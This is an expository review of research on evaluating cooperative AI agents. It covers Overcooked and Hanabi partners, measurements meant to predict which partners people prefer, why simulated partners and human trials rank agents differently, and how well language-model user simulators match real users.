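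The high correlation on Forced Coordination is less informative than it looks. One cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving area, so every soup requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter, which makes four interdependences. The averages in the table are also about four per soup, so on this layout the measure is nearly proportional to the number of soups.

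The low correlation on Counter Circuit is more informative, though the counts there were so small that a strong correlation would have been hard to find. It supports the narrower point that a team can score well without much cooperation. It doesn't show that the agents were bad partners, since two cooks who work separately without getting in each other's way may both be content.

Some evidence suggests that people wanted more help than they got. On Counter Circuit, the agents failed to follow up on between 70% and 98% of the human actions that could have started an interdependence. These figures probably overstate how often the agents ignored a request, because the measure counts any onion left on the counter as an offer, even if the player only wanted to put it down.

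Biswas and colleagues wrote a simulated partner that keeps putting onions on the counter for its teammate to cook. The agents HSP and FCP never completed a useful handoff with this partner and delivered no soup. COLE delivered 0.6 soups on average, compared with about 4.4 if both players had followed this division of work.

Biswas and colleagues don't compare these counts with people's preferences, so it's unclear whether players mind a partner that scores well but ignores their onions. Their last experiment suggests a way to find out. They retrained FCP, MEP and HSP with an extra reward for constructive interdependence, and the agents cooperated more in training while earning about the same task reward. If the old and new versions also score about the same with people, a trial of both would show which kind of partner Overcooked players prefer.

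## Can measurements taken without people predict which partner people prefer?

To avoid choosing an agent that people dislike, a developer who doesn't run a human trial needs a measurement that predicts people's preferences without their participation. Such measurements are not standard. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) says the field focuses on performance partly because human behaviour is difficult to model.

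In their 2025 Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues looked for measurements that would predict which partner people prefer. They collected about 20 kinds of publicly available agent, had each play 125 games with every other, and measured how the agents scored and behaved. Then 241 people played with eight of the agents and rated them, and the researchers correlated the ratings with the measurements.

### The measurements

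Three of the measurements are average scores. One is the self-play score, and the others come from two kinds of cross-play:

- Cross-play within an algorithm pairs agents that trained by the same method from different random seeds, such as two Other-Play agents. Rule-based agents have no seeds, so they have no such score.
- Cross-play between algorithms pairs agents built in different ways, such as Other-Play and SmartBot. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, reported that Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning did poorly in this test. They designed their own training method, Any-Play, to do better.

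The other measurements describe behaviour. Action entropy is a measure of how varied an agent's moves are:

action entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p*), where *p* is the share of the agent's moves that are of one kind

Two-player Hanabi has 20 kinds of move: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colours or five numbers. Action entropy is 0 for an agent that discards its first card on every turn, and log 20 (about 3.0 with natural logarithms) for one that makes all 20 moves equally often. A related measure, action-response entropy, is based on combinations of a move and the partner's reply.

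Instantaneous coordination measures how much an agent's move reveals about its partner's next move. Suppose an agent gives a hint on half its turns and discards on the other half. If its partner always plays a card after a hint and always discards after a discard, the value is log 2, or 0.69. If the partner's moves are unrelated to the agent's, the value is 0.

The last group is the rates of three moves that are plainly good or bad. Suppose the red stack has reached 2, and a player knows from hints that one of their cards is the red 3. Playing it is good because it earns a point at once, and discarding it is bad. Playing a card that they know is a red 1 is also bad because it loses a life. These labels are based only on the current turn, so discarding the red 3 could still be sensible if the partner is about to play the other copy.

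### The ratings

The measurements vary widely across the eight agents. RandomBot picks any legal move. HolmesBot and SmartBot follow hand-written rules. The other five learned by playing: Other-Play, Any-Play, and levels 1, 2 and 4 of Off-Belief Learning. Level 1 is the basic version described earlier, and each higher level assumes that its partner plays like the level below it.

Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each was practice. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about it. After each set of games, they rated their agreement with eight statements. Siu and colleagues added up the answers to six of them, including "I trust the bot to do the right thing" and "The bot is predictable," to get a teamwork rating. (They give its range as 0 to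 35, although six seven-point answers counted from 0 would reach 36.)

These are the Pearson correlations with the teamwork ratings:

| Measurement | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Cross-play within an algorithm | – | 0.234 |
| Cross-play between algorithms | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Action entropy | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Action-response entropy | 0.466 | 0.233 |
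| Instantaneous coordination | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.332 | 0.058 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.421 | 0.166 |
| Score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |

The values for instantaneous coordination come from fitting a curve, because the best-liked agents had intermediate values. The other values come from straight lines.

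### What RandomBot does to the correlations

RandomBot averaged 1.2 points in self-play, while the other seven agents averaged between 20.7 and 24.2. People also gave RandomBot the lowest ratings, and it accounts for most of the correlation between self-play scores and ratings. Self-play scores explain about 20% of the variation in ratings across all eight agents, but only 3% when RandomBot is excluded. Without RandomBot, the correlation between ratings and scores from cross-play between algorithms also almost disappears (p = 0.344).

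Among seven of the eight agents, those with more varied moves got higher ratings. The eighth, RandomBot, has the most varied moves and the lowest ratings, so including it makes the correlation between action entropy and ratings slightly negative. Siu and colleagues suggest using several of these measurements together as a reward in training. Rewarding variety alone would be dangerous, because an agent that maximised it would play like RandomBot.

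Playing unplayable cards correlates positively with people's preference for a partner (0.332) because RandomBot loses so early that it rarely has enough information to make this mistake knowingly. HolmesBot's games are also short. Excluding both agents, the correlation is −0.155 (p = 0.003), as expected if people dislike partners who waste lives.

The column without RandomBot is more useful, just as the ZSC-Eval comparison was more useful without the weak self-play agent. Even without RandomBot, the results may overstate how well the measurements predict people's preferences, because the researchers picked agents that differed widely, while a developer's candidates are often several versions of the same agent.

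### Eight agents, 482 ratings

Each of the 241 participants rated two agents, giving 482 ratings. The published p-values match a calculation that treats all 482 ratings as independent. For example, a correlation of −0.086 across 482 independent ratings has a p-value of about 0.06, the same as the published value for action entropy.

But each measurement taken without people has only one value per agent, so there are at most eight different values to compare with the ratings. As in the ZSC-Eval trial, recruiting more participants would not make up for the small number of agents. In their appendix, Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the large sample contributed to the low p-values and also look at the size of each correlation, but they still count the sample in people instead of agents.

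With one average rating per agent, a correlation would have to reach about 0.71 across eight agents, or about 0.75 across seven, to be statistically significant at the usual two-sided 5% level.

These figures can't be compared directly with the correlations in the table, which use individual ratings. People disagree a lot about the same agent. The appendix describes agents with almost identical self-play scores whose ratings cover nearly the whole scale. A measurement that gives each agent one number can't predict these disagreements, so even if it predicted every agent's average rating perfectly, its correlation with individual ratings would be well below 1.

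The two correlations are related as follows, if each agent counts in proportion to its number of ratings:

correlation with individual ratings = correlation with agents' average ratings × √(share of the variation in ratings that is between agents)

The appendix doesn't make this adjustment, but the published figures put limits on it. Without RandomBot, the curve for instantaneous coordination reaches 0.332. Its correlation with the average ratings can't be more than 1, so the square root must be at least 0.332. Dividing another measurement's correlation by 0.332 then gives the highest correlation it could have with the seven agents' average ratings. These are new calculations:

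| Measurement | Correlation with individual ratings | Highest possible correlation with average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 0.301 | 0.91 |
| Action-response entropy | 0.233 | 0.70 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.200 | −0.60 |
| Self-play score | 0.168 | 0.51 |
| Cross-play between algorithms | 0.047 | 0.14 |

Action entropy might therefore predict average ratings well. It is the only one of these five measures that could reach the 0.75 needed with seven agents. Self-play could be a moderate predictor at best, and cross-play between algorithms predicts almost nothing about how people rated these agents.

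Instantaneous coordination has the highest correlation in the original table, but that correlation comes from a curve, which fits a few points more easily than a straight line does. Even if seven agents' average ratings were unrelated to a measurement, a parabola would on average explain a third of the variation in them, compared with a sixth for a straight line. Siu and colleagues expected a curve before they saw the data, which makes the choice less arbitrary. However, they also expect the level of coordination people like best to vary by task, so a developer working on a different task would first have to run trials with people to find that level.

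### Is the score with people a worse guide?

Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts people's ratings better than its average score with people does. But their analysis doesn't quite test this.

Each agent's score with other agents was an average over many games, but the scores with people were individual participants' results. Those results depend on the cards and the player's skill as well as on the agent, and this extra variation can lower the correlation between the two sets of scores. A fairer comparison would use each agent's average score with people.

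The conclusion also depends on which agents the comparison includes. Self-play scores predict the ratings better than scores with people do, but only when RandomBot is included. Cross-play within an algorithm correlates slightly more strongly with the ratings than the score with people does (0.234 compared with 0.203), but it covers only the five learned agents.

The appendix gives some reason to think that average scores with people would predict their preferences well. People scored lower with Other-Play and Any-Play than with the Off-Belief Learning agents, and rated those two lower as well. Simulated cross-play between algorithms reversed this order, with Other-Play averaging 16.4 points, Any-Play 16.1, and the three Off-Belief Learning agents between 12.5 and 14.8.

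The choice of test partners may have caused this. Eight of the roughly 20 kinds of agent, including Other-Play and Any-Play, were versions of SAD, the self-play method described earlier. Other-Play and Any-Play played many of their test games with other versions of SAD, which probably raised their scores. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of partners could have produced a stronger or weaker correlation with people's ratings.

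The pool also contained no agents that imitate people, because the models the researchers wanted were not public. The study therefore doesn't show whether scores with a human proxy predict preferences. However, Off-Belief Learning scored much higher than Other-Play with the Hanabi proxies discussed earlier, so a proxy test might have ranked at least these two agents correctly.

### Rules or learning?

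In Siu and colleagues' 2021 trial, people preferred the rule-based SmartBot to Other-Play, which suggested they might dislike learned partners in general. The 2025 ratings are evidence against this, because the Off-Belief Learning agents were among the best rated. These agents are trained in a way that keeps them from forming private codes, which may make them easier for people to follow.

It is less certain whether the later trial repeated the 2021 finding, which was a clear preference for SmartBot. In the main text, Siu and colleagues call the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play "comparable" and say that this largely supports the 2021 finding, but comparable ratings would be evidence against it.

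According to the appendix, however, Other-Play and Any-Play have "markedly lower teamwork ratings than the other agents." Those agents include SmartBot, so this would agree with the 2021 trial. They also include RandomBot, which the main text describes as the lowest rated, so the appendix's wording can't be exactly right. Neither passage gives average ratings.

Participants also compared their two agents directly at the end, but these comparisons are unlikely to settle the question. Eight agents make 28 pairs, so fewer than nine people played with each pair on average. Other-Play was added to the experiment late and had the fewest players.

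If people really rated the two agents about equally, their inexperience could be the reason, since the novices in the 2021 trial did the same. In the later trial, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and many had never played. Siu and colleagues leave an analysis by experience to future work, but it would be useful because a measurement that predicts beginners' ratings might fail with experts.

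### Plainly bad moves

Siu and colleagues also wanted to know which moves bothered people, so they added a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable." Participants could click it whenever they liked, and clicking it did not affect the agent. The researchers gave no examples of questionable moves, to avoid influencing what people noticed.

Of the clicks that followed a discard, 13% were for cards the agent should have known were playable, and of those that followed a played card, 43% were for cards it should have known were unplayable. In the games without people, each mistake made up about 1% of moves or less for every agent except RandomBot, which discarded known playable cards about 4% of the time.

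This suggests that people notice plainly bad moves far more often than they would by chance. The comparison is rough, because agents may make more mistakes with people than with other agents. The clicks are still more direct evidence than the correlations, because they mark particular moves rather than reflecting every difference between agents. But most clicks followed other kinds of moves, so an agent could avoid these two mistakes and still annoy its partner.

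Without RandomBot, the teamwork rating is about 9 points lower for each percentage-point increase in the rate of discarding playable cards. But the seven agents' rates only range from about 0% to 0.5%, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.5 points. The two agents with the highest rates, HolmesBot and SmartBot, also differ from the learned agents in many other ways.

Siu and colleagues suggest that Other-Play and Any-Play got low ratings partly because they often played cards they should have known were unplayable. The measured rates barely support this. In the study's table, both agents made the mistake in 1.2% of moves, compared with 1.0% for levels 2 and 4 of Off-Belief Learning. (The main text contradicts the table, putting every agent except Other-Play below 0.5%.) The difference is about one extra mistake in 500 moves, or one in 15 games at roughly 33 moves a game. Participants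 played only four games with each agent.

The rates might differ more in games with people, whose hints could confuse some agents more than others. The researchers could check this in the games they recorded. To test whether bad moves cause the dislike, they could have people play with the same agent with and without a filter that blocks such moves.

A filter could also block good moves that look bad. Siu and colleagues cite the 37th move by the program AlphaGo in a Go game against the champion Lee Sedol, which observers first thought was a mistake and later recognised as the turning point. In a cooperative game, a partner who sees a move like that may stop trusting the agent before the move proves useful. Siu and colleagues recommend training agents to avoid such moves or explaining them to people beforehand.

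## Why do simulated partners and people order agents differently?

An agent can score much lower with people than in simulation and still keep its place in the ranking. What matters is whether it loses more than its rivals do. Let *S(a)* be agent *a*'s simulated score, *H(a)* its average team score with people, and

*d(a)* = *H(a)* − *S(a)*

For two agents *a* and *b*,

*H(a)* − *H(b)* = (*S(a)* − *S(b)*) + (*d(a)* − *d(b)*)

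The gap between two agents when they play with people equals their gap with simulated partners plus the difference between their values of *d*. A loss that is the same for every agent cancels out, so only unequal losses can change the order.

The order of two agents reverses only if the leader loses more points than the other agent and the difference is larger than its lead. Suppose agent A scores 100 in simulation and agent B scores 90, but with people they score 60 and 70. A loses 40 points and B loses 20, so A goes from 10 points ahead to 10 behind. If both had lost 30 points, A would still lead by 10. If each had kept 60% of its simulated score, A would have lost 40 points and B 36, and A would still lead by 6.

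The Hanabi scores discussed earlier include a reversal of this kind. SAD+AUX scores 11.9 points lower with people than in cross-play, while the rule-based Intentional AI scores 1.2 points higher, so SAD+AUX falls from ahead of Intentional AI to behind it. Unequal losses can also widen a lead. Other-Play loses only 6.7 points, so its lead over SAD+AUX grows.

Test partners similar to an agent's practice partners inflate its simulated score, which is one reason some agents' scores drop more than others' when they are paired with people. People's preference rankings can also differ from the simulated ranking for reasons that barely affect the score, such as a dislike of plainly bad moves.

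Researchers could test whether something else causes reversals by changing one feature of the simulated partner, keeping the same saved agents, and checking whether the ranking moves closer to the one from people. Most of the evidence below shows only that simulated partners differ from people in some way, not that the difference changes how the agents rank.

### Clones in unfamiliar situations

A cloned partner learns what people did in the situations they reached. If a tested agent leads the game into a situation those people didn't reach, the clone has little relevant data and may play badly. A bad move can then lead to another situation missing from its data, where its next move may be worse. Agents lead their partners into different situations, so some lose more points this way than others.

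Carroll and colleagues saw an extreme case with planning agents, which search ahead for a good sequence of moves. A planner that relied on the practice clone's predictions scored much less with the test clone than a planner that knew exactly what the test clone would do. Every agent in this experiment always took its most likely action, so a pair that fell into a loop often stayed there for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. A person would probably have tried something else. But the planners didn't play with people, so this comparison doesn't show how trials with people would have ranked them.

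*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes cloned Overcooked partners that stay in one place most of the time. Researchers have dealt with stuck clones in different ways. Carroll and colleagues made a stuck clone take a random action, while others removed the "stay" action from the clone's options. These fixes produce different test partners from similar data, which makes published results hard to compare. Removing "stay" may also make a clone less realistic, since people in the FCP trial spent much of the game standing still, and an agent's ability to cope with an idle partner would then count for less in tests.

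Dizdarević and colleagues used a more thorough remedy, an extra training stage for their Hanabi proxies. In three-player games between copies of the same partner, it cut the share of games that scored zero from about 71% to 0.3%. The extra stage makes the partners sturdier, but no one has tested whether it also makes tests with them rank agents more as trials with people do.

Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining the clone on them. This would supply the situations missing from the clone's training data, but each new agent might need its own round of games with people, which simulation is supposed to make unnecessary.

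Even in familiar situations, one clone may represent only some of the people it learned from. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* maps playing styles, and the clone covers only part of the area that human games cover. The map comes from GAMMA's own model of players, so it isn't independent evidence that GAMMA's partners are more representative. If the map is right, an agent that fails with the missing styles would lose points with people but not with the clone.

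Agents also do worse in unfamiliar situations, and how much worse depends on their training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* shows this with a small game that has two goals, where both players must stand on the same one. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved to new places. CEC, an agent that had trained with itself on many arrangements of the goals, handled new places but did worse with new partners. When both the places and the partners were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP, which had trained with varied partners on many arrangements.

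The same project tested CECP in Overcooked. CECP had never trained on the five standard kitchens, while most of its rivals had trained on each of them. It still came first in cross-play, with a cloned human proxy and with 73 people, although the human trial covered only Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Perhaps CECP had trained on so many kitchens that few situations were new to it, whoever its partner was. This would keep its losses small, but the experiment didn't measure how often each agent encountered an unfamiliar situation.

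### People adapt to their partners

People change how they play as they get to know an agent. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues' self-play and PBT agents kept trying to deliver soup by one route, even when a person was standing in the way. People figured this out and stayed off that route.

Carroll and colleagues guess that the clone-trained agent had a smaller lead with people than in simulation because people learn to work around their partner. This helps most when the partner has rigid habits, so the self-play and PBT agents would gain more from it than the clone-trained agent. Their trial didn't test this. The same explanation fits the reversal on Coordination Ring in Li and colleagues' trial, where people quickly learned MEP's fixed route and scored slightly higher with MEP than with COLE.

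*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) provides more direct evidence of adaptation. In its experiment, 150 people played a card game called The Mind with rule-based partners. The two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play all of them in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's next card is how long the partner waits. Each person played ten levels with one partner, starting with one card each and ending with ten.

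A "linear" partner waits in proportion to the gap between the last card played and its own lowest card. A "Bayesian" partner also treats the other player's silence as evidence that they hold a high card. Some versions of both adjust their speed to the person. To separate the person's learning from the partner's adjustments, Yang and colleagues counted how often each player played too early in these versions:

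| Partner | Person's error rate, first third of their cards | Person's error rate, last third |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, adjusts its speed | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| Bayesian, adjusts its speed | 14.6% | 10.7% |

Both improvements are statistically significant, while the partners' own error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The deals probably don't explain all of the improvement. The language model GPT-6 played the same deals, and its error rate barely changed with the linear partner (9.5% to 9.4%), but fell from 10.0% to 7.2% with the Bayesian partner, almost as large an improvement as people's.

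The gap between people's error rates with the two partners shrank from 4.2 points to 1.9, as it would if people adapt more to the harder partner. But judging from the published test statistics, the difference in improvement could be due to chance, and the partners' ranking didn't change. Because each person had only one partner, the study can't separate learning that partner's habits from getting better at the game. Giving people a new partner halfway through would help separate the two.

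Most human proxies have fixed parameters, so they don't learn from one game to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that such proxies can still adapt their behaviour within a game. Their proxies remember the earlier moves in a game, so after an unexpected hint they can allow for the possibility that the partner is using a different convention. Carroll and colleagues' clones can't do this because they see only the current state of the kitchen.

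This is a good answer for adaptation within a game, but a person who plays ten games with an agent can also learn from one game to the next. The proxies also had few examples of players reacting to partners who don't use the H-Group conventions. If adaptation changes the order of agents, a proxy without memory between games should match people's first games with an agent better than their later ones.

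### A simulated partner that learns

Carroll and colleagues also suggested modelling how people learn. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) did this with a cognitive model and then tested the model's predictions with people.

Their model uses instance-based learning, a theory in which people choose by recalling similar past experiences. It stores each experience as an instance, which records the situation, the choice and the outcome. The value of an option is a weighted average of past outcomes:

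value = sum of (weight of instance × its outcome)

Instances get more weight if they are recent, frequent or similar to the current situation, and random noise imitates imperfect memory. Ignoring the noise, with the settings that Seow and colleagues used, an instance from one trial ago has about seven times the weight of an equally similar one from four trials ago. If 40 people were rescued in the recent instance and 20 in the older one, the option's value is about 37.5.

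They combined this with level-k reasoning, a theory of how far players think ahead about each other. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player assumes its partner is at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes its partner is at level 1. In this study, the level-1 agent ignored its partner and learned only from its own choices and their outcomes. The level-2 agent used a level-1 model to predict its partner's choice, then chose what should work best with it.

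The task was a rescue from a burning building. A medic and a firefighter each chose one of two rooms, which differed in size, distance from the entrance and intensity of fire. There were 30 trials of each of three types:

- In "individual" trials, one room was the better choice whatever the partner did.
- In "together" trials, the players did best in the same room, where the firefighter could hold back the fire for the medic.
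- In "separate" trials, each room held few victims, so the players did best by splitting up.

In simulation, a level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent did better than two agents at the same level. The advantage was clear on separate trials, smaller on together trials and absent on individual trials. The level-2 agent could predict where its partner would go and choose accordingly.

Seow and colleagues then recruited 240 people online and analysed the results of 194 who passed their checks. Each person played with one of four partners. To keep people at level 1, the experimenters hid the partner's choices from them. These are the average payoffs, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result on a trial to 1 for the best:

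| Partner | Average payoff with people |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.86 |
| Level 1 | 0.65 |
| Level 2 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.54 |

The level-2 agent's simulated advantage disappeared in trials with people. The estimated difference between it and the level-1 agent was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.008. That standard error is probably too small, because the analysis apparently treats all 17,460 trials as independent, although each person completed 90 of them. The estimate also averages over all three types of trial, which would dilute an advantage on separate trials.

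Seow and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the level-2 agent predicted people badly. With its standard settings, the level-1 model matched people's choices at most 65% of the time, while guessing between two rooms would match them 50% of the time. The level-2 agent needs good predictions to gain its advantage. The level-1 agent makes none, so its performance could drop less when people behave unexpectedly.

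To test this explanation, they fitted the model's settings to each person, which raised the match to 80% by the fifth block of trials. They then reran the task with each person's recorded choices as the human side. On "separate" trials, where the two partners should split up, the level-2 agent with fitted settings improved over time relative to its standard version. The level-1 agent with fitted settings did worse than its standard version, as expected of an agent that imitates its partner.

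These reruns support the explanation but probably exaggerate the benefit. The recorded people couldn't react to the payoffs the changed agents would have produced. The settings were also fitted to the same choices the agent then had to predict, which wouldn't be possible with a new partner. A stronger test would involve people who can respond, and would fit the model during the first few trials and use it for the rest.

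Alternatively, people may have thought about their partner even without seeing its choices, in which case the level-2 agent would have been wrong to treat them as level-1 players. Seow and colleagues didn't test this. Either way, their study shows that tests with a simulated partner can wrongly predict which agent will do better with people, even when that partner learns from experience.

### Differences in skill

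A proxy's skill depends on whose games it was trained on and on its designers' choices. Besides dropping low-scoring games, Carroll and colleagues trained five practice clones and five test clones for each layout, then picked one of each by hand so that the test clone scored slightly higher than the practice clone. This was a reasonable correction, since clones tend to play worse than the people they copy, but it means the experimenters partly chose how skilled the simulated person would be.

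Unlike a clone that plays too badly, the Hanabi proxies play too well to represent novices. None of the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released scored below 13. If the full dataset is similar, the proxies had few examples of a beginner who misreads hints and loses all three lives. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players mix and adapt the H-Group techniques, so the data contain a variety of styles, but they are the styles of experienced players.

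There is some experimental evidence that a partner's skill changes the performance gaps between agents. Wang and colleagues divided their simulated partners into moderate and expert groups by their self-play scores. Training an agent with more practice partners helped less when the test partners were experts.

But all of these partners were programs. To test whether skill also explains disagreements with people, researchers could build one proxy from beginners' games and another from experts' games, then compare each proxy's ranking of agents with the rankings from trials with beginners and experts. Experts in one Hanabi trial rated Other-Play lower than novices did, which suggests that this comparison would be worthwhile, at least for rankings based on people's preferences.

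### Tasks that are too easy

On an easy task, most agents score similarly with simulated partners, so a small difference in how much their scores drop with people can reverse their order. The easy task doesn't cause that difference, but it makes a reversal more likely by keeping the simulated scores close.

Because the training methods performed similarly in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, Wang and colleagues tested more difficult kitchens. In Bothway Coordination, both cooks can reach the onions and pots, but only one can reach the dishes and the serving area. In Blocked Corridor, a passage joins the two halves of the kitchen, and only one cook can use it at a time. They also made multi-recipe versions of three older layouts.

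The training methods' scores spread further apart in the new kitchens and with several recipes. A larger population of practice partners clearly helped only with several recipes, so the simpler tasks alone wouldn't have clearly shown this benefit. These results come from simulations. The human trial didn't include the harder kitchens, so it doesn't show whether people would rank the agents the same way there.

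Making a task harder can also make the proxy worse, as the clones' poor play on Counter Circuit suggests. A harder kitchen could widen the gaps between agents but make their ranking less accurate, if it causes the proxy to make mistakes that lower some agents' scores much more than others'.

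## Do language-model agents rank the same with simulated users as with real ones?

When a language-model agent helps someone through conversation, a test can use a second language model, called a simulated user, to play the person. (DeepSeek-R1's Hanabi results came from a different set-up, in which the language model was only the tested agent.) Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare such tests, or tests with no user at all, with human trials. Only one ranks more than two agents both ways, and its two rankings agreed closely on one task and hardly at all on another.

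### What happens in a test

*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test in which the agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. The simulated user gets written instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent can't see these instructions, but it has the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The two exchange messages until the user ends the conversation. The agent passes only if the final records match the answer key exactly and its messages include the information the customer asked for, with no partial credit. *J-tau* (2026) describes a newer set of tasks, in telephone support, where the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them.

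In a human trial, researchers give a person the same instructions and ask them to play the customer, so the "real" users in these comparisons are paid participants playing a role.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows the same shop task with a simulated user and with a real one. The customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The simulated user, GPT-4o, gives the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and says it doesn't remember the order number. The agent finds the order at once. The simulated user confirms that it wants to return only the purifier and get the refund through PayPal, and the task ends after three turns.

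The person types only the name and ZIP code. The agent fails to verify them and asks again, so the person tries a username. When the agent asks which order it is, the person isn't sure. This conversation takes eight turns. Both users gave the same name and ZIP code, so the failed check may have been the agent's mistake, but the person's short answers also gave it less information.

### Nine assistants ranked both ways

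*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language-model assistants from 2024 on two tasks, tutoring people in maths and helping them write a document. The researchers recruited 107 people and collected about 50 conversations per assistant on each task. After each conversation, the person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the user, and a separate GPT-4o rater read the conversation and scored the assistant.

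Dou and colleagues tried 11 ways of prompting the simulated user. The basic prompt in the table tells it to reason before each message. The profile prompt adds a description of how a particular person writes and behaves, and the table uses the version that Dou and colleagues judged best for each task. These are the Spearman correlations across the nine assistants:

| What the ratings measure | Basic prompt | Profile prompt | Range over all 11 prompts |
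|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring: the assistant | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| Writing: the assistant | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.47 |
| Writing: the finished document | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.57 to 0.90 |

In tutoring, the simulation ranked the assistants much as people did. With the basic prompt, Kendall's tau was 0.89, so 34 of the 36 pairs of assistants were in the same order. People's average ratings ran from 5.6 to 8.4, so the differences to be detected were large.

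For writing tasks, people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. The other two, both versions of Microsoft's Phi-3, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time. If each assistant's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of 51 ratings has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The top seven assistants' averages span only 0.37 points, so people's ranking of them could be largely due to chance, and even a perfect simulator might not reproduce it.

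The low correlations for writing are also about what guessing would produce. If both rankings put the weakest Phi-3 model last and order the other eight at random, the average Spearman correlation is 0.30. The Pearson correlations are much higher, at 0.86 to 0.96, but mostly because of that one weak model. Based on people's average ratings, a simulator that gave it a low score and gave all the others the same higher score would reach about 0.91.

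Dou and colleagues emphasise a different result, Spearman correlations of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing with the profile prompts. These are calculated over 27 groups, made by splitting each of the nine assistants' conversations by problem difficulty or document type. They chose this level because it is less noisy than single conversations and more detailed than one average per assistant. But it mixes differences between assistants with differences between tasks, and a developer choosing an assistant needs to know how the nine assistants rank overall. In tutoring, the profile raised the correlation over the 27 groups from 0.61 to 0.77, while the correlation over the nine assistants fell from 0.97 to 0.88. With so few assistants, the fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the profile improved their ranking.

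The profiles may also have given the simulated users an unfair advantage. Dou and colleagues based each profile on a person's real conversation with the assistant, then compared the simulated user's rating with that person's rating. A profile can record that the person expressed frustration, which is a clue to how well the assistant did. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversations to use.

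They then ranked 18 assistants, including GPT-5, using their best simulators and no people. On writing tasks, 17 of the 18 got ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. Llama 3.1 8B, which people had rated second of the original nine, came 17th, behind four assistants that people had rated slightly lower. The simulator and the topics had changed, so this doesn't clearly show that simulated users reverse people's ranking, but rating gaps this small are a poor basis for choosing a writing assistant.

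Even a correct ranking of tutors by people's ratings wouldn't show which one helps people most. Calculated from the published averages, the Spearman correlation between people's ratings and the share who reached the right answer is 0.30. Phi-3 medium had the second-lowest rating but the highest share of right answers (79%). That figure is not very reliable, because people chose their own problems and the comparison leaves out conversations in which the tutor immediately gave away the solution.

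### Two chatbots with and without people

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, compared GPT-4o with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recruited 650 people for their main study and had them use one of the chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions. Some went straight to the chatbot, and others first tried each question alone. In the test without people, each chatbot received the full question and answer options directly, with no simulated user. The table gives GPT-4o's lead in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies:

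| Subject | No user | People who went straight to the chatbot | People who tried the question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| High school maths | 21 | 8 | 9 |
| College maths | 32 | 6 | 4 |
| Physics | 35 | 17 | 11 |
| Moral scenarios | 23 | 7 | 4 |

GPT-4o stayed ahead or level in every subject, but its average lead shrank from 25 points to 9 or 5. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, GPT-4o's average fell by about 10 points and Llama's rose by about 6. The same changes would reverse the order of two chatbots if the leader started less than 16 points ahead.

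People often left out part of the question or asked a different one, which hurt GPT-4o more than Llama because GPT-4o answered more questions correctly on its own. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone, and found that it had given the person the correct answer in only 36% of them. People also caught some of the chatbots' mistakes, particularly Llama's.

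### Comparisons with a single agent

The two τ-bench studies tested only one agent with people, so they can show whether simulated success rates are too high or too low, but not whether agents rank differently with simulated users than with real ones.

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer with an agent based on GPT-5.2 in 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. When each of 31 language models simulated the customer instead, the agent's success rate was as high as 77.8%, and it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues also tested an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated users.

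In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 shop tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as the simulated user, then picked three at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. The agent's average success rate with the simulated user was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

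The differences are larger when tasks are grouped by how often they succeeded in simulation. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success. How the tasks were picked explains part of the first gap. A task that normally succeeds one time in five will fail five times running about a third of the time, so a second round of simulation would probably have produced some successes too.

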